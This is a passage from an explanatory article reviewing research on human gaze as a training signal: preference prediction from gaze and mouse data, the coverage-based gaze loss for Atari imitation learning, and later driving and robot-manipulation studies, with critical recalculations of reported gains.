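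Microphones are cheaper, and the lab's 2022 study of teachers' speech tested whether sound could reveal the steps of a task and the teacher's mistakes. Saran and colleagues trained classifiers on speech from people asked to narrate. These classifiers detected errors with F1 scores of 0.89 for opening a box and 0.82 for cutting fruit, compared with 0.72 and 0.67 for classifiers that used video.

These results depended heavily on human annotators' labels for the speech, such as surprised, frustrated or normal. With only automatically computed features, such as pitch and loudness, the scores for errors fell to about 0.55, compared with up to 0.47 for guessing. The labels may also have revealed when a step was under way, because the annotators attached them to the steps and errors they had marked. In the narrated videos, they labelled speech as normal for 92% of the time during steps. Between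 steps, they did so for less than 1% of the time, although people were talking for 42% of it.

The other half of the participants, who were not asked to narrate, matter more for unintended signals. The annotators found no audible frustration among them, even during mistakes.

### Gaze and mouse movements with chatbots

A different group at UMass Amherst tested gaze as a sign of what people prefer to read. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) collected 1,336 questions that 59 online workers asked chatbots. Software estimated the workers' gaze from their webcams and recorded their mouse movements about ten times a second. In just over half the cases, the workers saw two answers side by side and chose the better one.

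The researchers then tried to predict these choices. A model that used only the text was right 55% of the time, barely above chance. A model that used mouse and gaze features, such as how long people spent on each answer and how far they read, was right 64% of the time. Its accuracy fell to 62.7% without the gaze features and to 60.9% without the mouse features, so the mouse features were more useful.

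Part of the gain may come from the method. Chang and colleagues chose the 50 most useful features using all the data, including the answers they later tested on. When they kept every feature, accuracy was 60.7%. The two models also differed in kind, and adding the same features to the text model raised its accuracy only to 59%.

Where people looked depended partly on the layout. They looked mostly at the opening words of the right-hand answer and a little further down in the left-hand one. Gaze was most useful for short answers. People had to scroll through longer ones, so the mouse followed their reading fairly closely.

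Chang and colleagues also used the predicted preferences to train eight small language models. Another AI model scored their outputs from 1 to 10. Predictions from the text alone improved the average score by 0.12, and predictions that included mouse movements but no gaze improved it by 0.35. Adding gaze reduced the improvement to 0.19, which the researchers attribute to overfitting to noise in the webcam data.

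## Does knowing where people look make imitation learning work better?

The robot in the ladle task had to choose between only two objects, while a network that learns a video game from a person's play has to find the few pixels that matter for the next move among thousands. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, the ball takes up only a few pixels, and a network can easily respond to the big coloured wall instead. Saran and Short's method, coverage-based gaze loss (CGL), penalises a network during training when it ignores a part of the screen that the player looked at.

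### How the penalty works

The networks in question are convolutional: they pass an image through layers of filters, and each filter produces a coarse map of where on the screen it responds. CGL combines the maps from the last of these layers into a single map f. It then rescales f so that all its values are positive and add up to 1:

f′ᵢⱼ = exp(fᵢⱼ) / Σₖₗ exp(fₖₗ)

The player's gaze becomes a similar map g, which also adds up to 1 and is highest where the player looked. The penalty compares the two:

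CGL(g, f′) = Σᵢⱼ gᵢⱼ · log( (gᵢⱼ + ε) / (f′ᵢⱼ + ε) )

Here i and j are the row and column of a cell in the map, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Apart from ε, this is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one distribution fits another.

Suppose the screen has only four cells and the player looks at the ball and the paddle equally, so that g is 0.5 for each of them and 0 for the wall and the score display. The penalties for four possible networks (with invented numbers and natural logarithms) are:

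| Network | Ball | Paddle | Wall | Score display | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the player | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Also attends elsewhere | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| Spreads attention evenly | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| Misses the paddle | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.62 |

Missing the paddle adds the most to the loss, because the logarithm grows rapidly as f′ approaches zero. The wall and the score display add no terms, since g is zero there. CGL still penalizes attention to them, but only mildly and indirectly, because the map has to add up to 1 and attention on the wall leaves less for the ball and the paddle.

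Saran and Short wanted this leniency because people can attend to things without looking at them. They also compared human gaze with the attention of agents trained by reinforcement learning on six games. In each game, human gaze matched the attention of that game's agent better than that of the other five, although in Phoenix the difference was tiny (3.55 against 3.59 for the next best, where lower is better). In Breakout, the agent attended to more of the screen than people looked at.

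For behavioural cloning, the full training loss is

L = Σ [ −(1 − α) · log π(a | s) + α · CGL(g(s), f′(s)) ]

The first part is the usual behavioural cloning loss for the player's action a on screen s, where π is the network's policy. The weight α, between 0 and 1, sets how much gaze matters compared with copying the player's actions.

### Gaze in training only

The penalty applies only during training, so the trained network plays from the screen alone. An earlier method, attention guided imitation learning (*AGIL*; Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2018), trains one network to predict where a person would look, multiplies the screen by that prediction, and feeds the result into a second channel of the playing network. The gaze network therefore has to keep running during play, and the second channel adds parameters, the numbers a network learns. On the eight games tested, AGIL raised scores by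 between 3% and 1,144% over plain behavioural cloning.

Some of AGIL's benefit seems to come from its larger network. Saran and Short replaced the gaze-weighted screen in the second channel with the ordinary screen. With 300 minutes of demonstrations per game, this version beat plain behavioural cloning by 28% on average without using any gaze data, compared with 52% for AGIL. CGL does not change the network's size.

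### Three methods and twenty games

Saran and Short added CGL to behavioural cloning and to two other methods. One of these, behavioural cloning from observation (BCO), is for recordings that show the screen but not the player's actions. The agent first experiments on its own to learn which action leads from one screen to the next. It then uses what it learned to guess the player's actions, and copies them.

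T-REX, which Niekum had co-written in 2019, is a form of inverse reinforcement learning. It starts from demonstrations ranked from worst to best and trains a network r̂ to score individual screens. If τⱼ ranks above τᵢ, training raises

exp(Σ r̂(s) over τⱼ) / [ exp(Σ r̂(s) over τᵢ) + exp(Σ r̂(s) over τⱼ) ]

which is the probability that the learned reward assigns to the correct ranking. Reinforcement learning then uses r̂ as the reward function. Because the learner only has to explain why one demonstration is better than another, it can in principle outperform the demonstrators. In these experiments the rankings came from the real game scores.

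The demonstrations covered 20 Atari games and came from Atari-HEAD, a public dataset in which an eye tracker recorded four players' gaze 1,000 times a second. Saran and Short trained a network on these recordings to predict a gaze heatmap for each screen, which they used in the penalty. The game paused at every frame until the player pressed a key, although players could hold a key down to keep it moving. Players therefore had time to look at everything that mattered, unlike a driver in traffic. *Imitation Learning with Human Eye Gaze via Multi-Objective Prediction* (2021) raises the same issue about AGIL's data and focuses instead on tasks that run in real time.

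### What is behind the average gains?

The headline results are average gains of 95% for behavioural cloning, 343% for BCO and 390% for T-REX. A few games strongly influence all three averages. The last two columns below are recalculated from the paper's per-game scores and do not appear in the paper.

| Method and data per game | Reported average gain | Largest gain | Median gain | Average without the largest |
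|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning, 15 minutes | 95% | Montezuma's Revenge, 100 to 1,200 points | 47% | 42% |
| BCO, 300 minutes | 343% | Centipede, 184 to 8,391 points | 11% | 101% |
| T-REX, 30 minutes | 390% | Frostbite, 1 to 37 points | 71% | 177% |

The behavioural cloning result is the best supported. Scores rose in 19 of the 20 games, and the median gain of 47% is still large. CGL also beat AGIL in 15 of the 20 games with this little data, and AGIL's median gain was only 8%.

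The BCO result is much weaker. Saran and Short tested whether gaze adds anything to what is already visible on the screen by replacing the gaze map with a map of on-screen motion. With 300 minutes of data, the average gain was 343% with gaze and 213% with motion, but this lead comes from Centipede. Across the sixteen other games that count towards both averages, the gain is about 108% with either map (again a recalculation). The averages also leave out any rise from a score of zero, because a percentage gain from zero is undefined. Motion's average therefore excludes Road Runner, where motion raised the score from 0 to 957 and gaze left it at 0.

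Some of BCO's gains may not reflect skill. In Name This Game, the agent trained with gaze and the agent trained with motion each scored exactly 2,770 points in all 30 of their test episodes, a gain of 139%. They were probably repeating the same moves whatever was on the screen.

T-REX's largest gain, on Frostbite, is nearly meaningless because plain behavioural cloning scored 1,628 on that game with half the data. The Breakout result is more convincing, as gaze raised the score from 46 to 387 with 30 minutes of data and from 53 to 438 with 300 minutes. Attention maps also showed that the reward network had started to respond to the ball. In Ms. Pac-Man, where the player watched two places at once, the network didn't attend to both, and the score fell from 967 to 577 with 30 minutes of data.

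Saran and Short list the tuning of α as a limitation. They tried seven values for behavioural cloning and nine for the other two methods. If they chose among them by final game score, the gaze version had several attempts at each game and the plain version had one, which would inflate the gains. Chance probably affects the scores too. Each score is an average over 30 episodes, which does not show how much it would change if the same network were retrained. On 8 of the 20 games, plain behavioural cloning scored lower with 300 minutes of data than with 15, so the baselines look unstable.

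### Copying the wrong cue

Gaze might help by reducing causal confusion, in which a learner responds to something that merely accompanies the demonstrator's action, like the parked van in the earlier driving example, instead of to the action's cause. A dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes is a worse problem if the car's camera films it. The light predicts braking perfectly in the recordings, so a network may learn to brake when the light is on. But when the network drives, the light stays off until it brakes, so it may never start braking. More recordings of the same kind would not help, but the driver's gaze might, because the driver is not looking at the light.

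Saran and Short ran a similar test by printing the player's previous action on the screen. Players often repeat an action, so copying the printed one often matches the recordings but doesn't work for playing the game. Scores fell by 34% on average with CGL and by 48% without it. Much of this difference comes from Enduro, where the CGL agent's score went from about 4 points to 8, which enters the average as a 98% rise. Excluding Enduro, scores fell by 41% with CGL and by 47% without it.

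The paper also reports that CGL beat plain behavioural cloning by an average of 571% on these altered screens, but most of that figure comes from one game, Hero. Plain behavioural cloning fell from 13,255 points to 110 there, while the CGL agent still scored 10,038. Without Hero, the average advantage falls to 100%, and the median is 49%, about the same as on the normal screens. Gaze clearly prevented a collapse in Hero, but it gave no additional help on the altered screens in a typical game, so these results only weakly support the idea that CGL works by reducing causal confusion.

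### Teaching a car what to ignore

Niekum returned to the problem in a driving study he co-authored, *Gaze Supervision for Mitigating Causal Confusion in Driving Agents* (Biswas, Pardhi and colleagues, 2024). The study started with an existing driving network that sometimes moved off at a red light when the oncoming traffic moved. While waiting at one red light, the network responded mostly to irrelevant parts of the image, such as the base of the traffic light.

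The researchers recorded people driving in a virtual-reality simulator with eye tracking. Seven drivers took part, and after exclusions for motion sickness and recording problems there were 17 usable routes, or about 70 minutes. For each camera image x, the researchers made two altered copies. In x⁺ they blurred the regions the driver had not looked at, and in x⁻ they blurred the regions the driver had looked at. They then trained the network with the loss

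max( ‖φ(x) − φ(x⁺)‖² − ‖φ(x) − φ(x⁻)‖² + m, 0 )

where φ is the network's output and m is a fixed margin. The loss is zero only if blurring what the driver looked at changes the output by more than blurring everything else, with the margin to spare. CGL acts on where a network is active, whereas this loss acts on what changes its decisions, which is closer to the actual problem.

The network's driving score was 7.0 at the start, 7.8 after further training that included the human driving but no gaze, and 9.6 when the training also included gaze. Adding gaze therefore raised the score by 1.8 points more than the driving data did without it. But the scale goes up to 100, so all three versions drove badly, and the paper gives no margins of error.

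### GABRIL and a new test of CGL

Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025), in *GABRIL*, proposed a stricter penalty than CGL and tested the older methods against it. Their loss is

L = (1 / NM) Σ ‖φ(ψ(o)) − g‖²

Here ψ(o) is the network's activity in response to image o, φ turns that activity into a map, and g is the gaze map. N is the number of images and M is the number of pixels in each. The loss adds up the squared difference between the two maps at every pixel, so attention to a place the person ignored directly increases the loss. GABRIL therefore penalizes attention to the dashboard light, which CGL doesn't do.

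GABRIL may also suppress things that people attend to without looking at them. It reduces this risk by including gaze from just before and after the current moment, giving less weight to gaze further away in time. An object that the player glanced at shortly before therefore still counts.

The researchers recorded 1,160 minutes of play on 15 Atari games, because behavioural cloning had done poorly on the older dataset in their first trials. For each method and game, they trained eight networks and tested each on 100 episodes. They also recorded 71 minutes of simulated driving. The Atari columns below show the average gain over behavioural cloning, and the driving columns show scores out of 100.

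| Method | Atari | Atari with past actions shown | Driving, familiar routes | Driving, new routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 0% | 0% | 49.7 | 17.0 |
| CGL | 1.4% | 0.8% | 37.1 | 11.6 |
| Blurring method of Biswas and colleagues | 1.3% | 0.6% | 54.4 | 18.0 |
| AGIL | 3.5% | 8.0% | 52.7 | 25.4 |
| GABRIL | 13.0% | 27.1% | 57.9 | 25.6 |

CGL's gain almost disappeared in Atari, and in driving CGL did worse than using no gaze. This seriously weakens the original result, because the Atari test repeated the training, while Saran and Short's scores do not show how much results would vary between training runs. The Atari test was not an exact replication, since it used different players, recordings and gaze maps, and the people running it had a competing method to promote. The driving results are less certain because Banayeeanzade and colleagues trained only one network per method.

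GABRIL's gain doubled when the screen showed past actions, as one would expect if penalising attention to irrelevant places helps against causal confusion. OREO, a method that uses no gaze and randomly hides whole objects during training, also gained 13.0% on normal screens. It gained 11.3% with past actions shown, so gaze seems most useful when there is a misleading cue to ignore. Combining the two methods gave gains of 21.9% on normal screens and 29.3% with past actions shown.

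### Does the gaze have to be human?

Some of the same researchers soon replaced the eye tracker with a vision-language model, an AI model that handles both images and text. In *AutoFocus-IL*, Gong, Bahrani and colleagues (2025) asked the model to pick out the objects that mattered in each recording, then penalised the driving network for activity anywhere else. The network scored 62.4 on familiar routes and 30.2 on new ones, in each case about 2 points above the best method that used human gaze. The standard errors were 3.9 and 2.8, so the results show that the model's choices were about as useful as human gaze, but not that they were better.

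Researchers have also applied gaze penalties to vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and produce a robot's movements. These models already compute how much weight to give each patch of the image, so a penalty can act on those weights directly. Pani and Yang (2026), in *Gaze-Regularized Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation*, cite CGL as a forerunner and use the same divergence in the same direction. Their gaze maps came from a network that predicts where people would look. Average success on a set of simulated tasks rose from 82.0% to 90.8%.

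The largest test so far, published in October 2026, used real gaze. For *GazeAct*, Pani, Yuan and colleagues (2026) collected 12,000 demonstrations of 40 tasks from 20 people, who operated a robot remotely while an eye tracker recorded where they looked on its camera feed. They trained the robot with and without the gaze penalty and ran each version 100 times on each of 18 tasks, such as opening a rice cooker or putting a pill in a case. The gaze penalty raised average success from 48.1% to 58.6%, with gains on every task. Half of the trials included changes such as moved objects or new distractors, and in those trials success rose from 40.3% to 50.3%.

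On six of the tasks, the researchers also varied where the attention maps came from:

| Source of the maps | Average success |
|---|---|
| No penalty | 59.5% |
| Equal weight everywhere | 49.5% |
| Centre of the image | 55.5% |
| Predicted gaze | 67.2% |
| Recorded human gaze | 73.5% |

A penalty that only shaped attention would not have worked, since the two uninformative maps made performance worse. Predicted gaze, which doesn't require tracking the operator's eyes, gave a little over half of the benefit.

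Results are still sensitive to the weight of the penalty. The best weight, 0.001, raised average success by 14 points on the six tasks used to compare weights. At 0.01, average success on those tasks was 58.0%, slightly below the result without gaze, and at 10 it was 38.0%. On the other twelve tasks, success rose by about 9 points at the best weight (a recalculation), so the benefit was not confined to the first six.

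CGL's central idea is to penalize a model, only during training, for overlooking what people look at. This idea therefore has better support from robot experiments in 2026 than from the Atari games where it began. Pani and colleagues did not compare human gaze with objects chosen by a vision-language model, as in AutoFocus-IL. That comparison would show whether an eye tracker is worth using.
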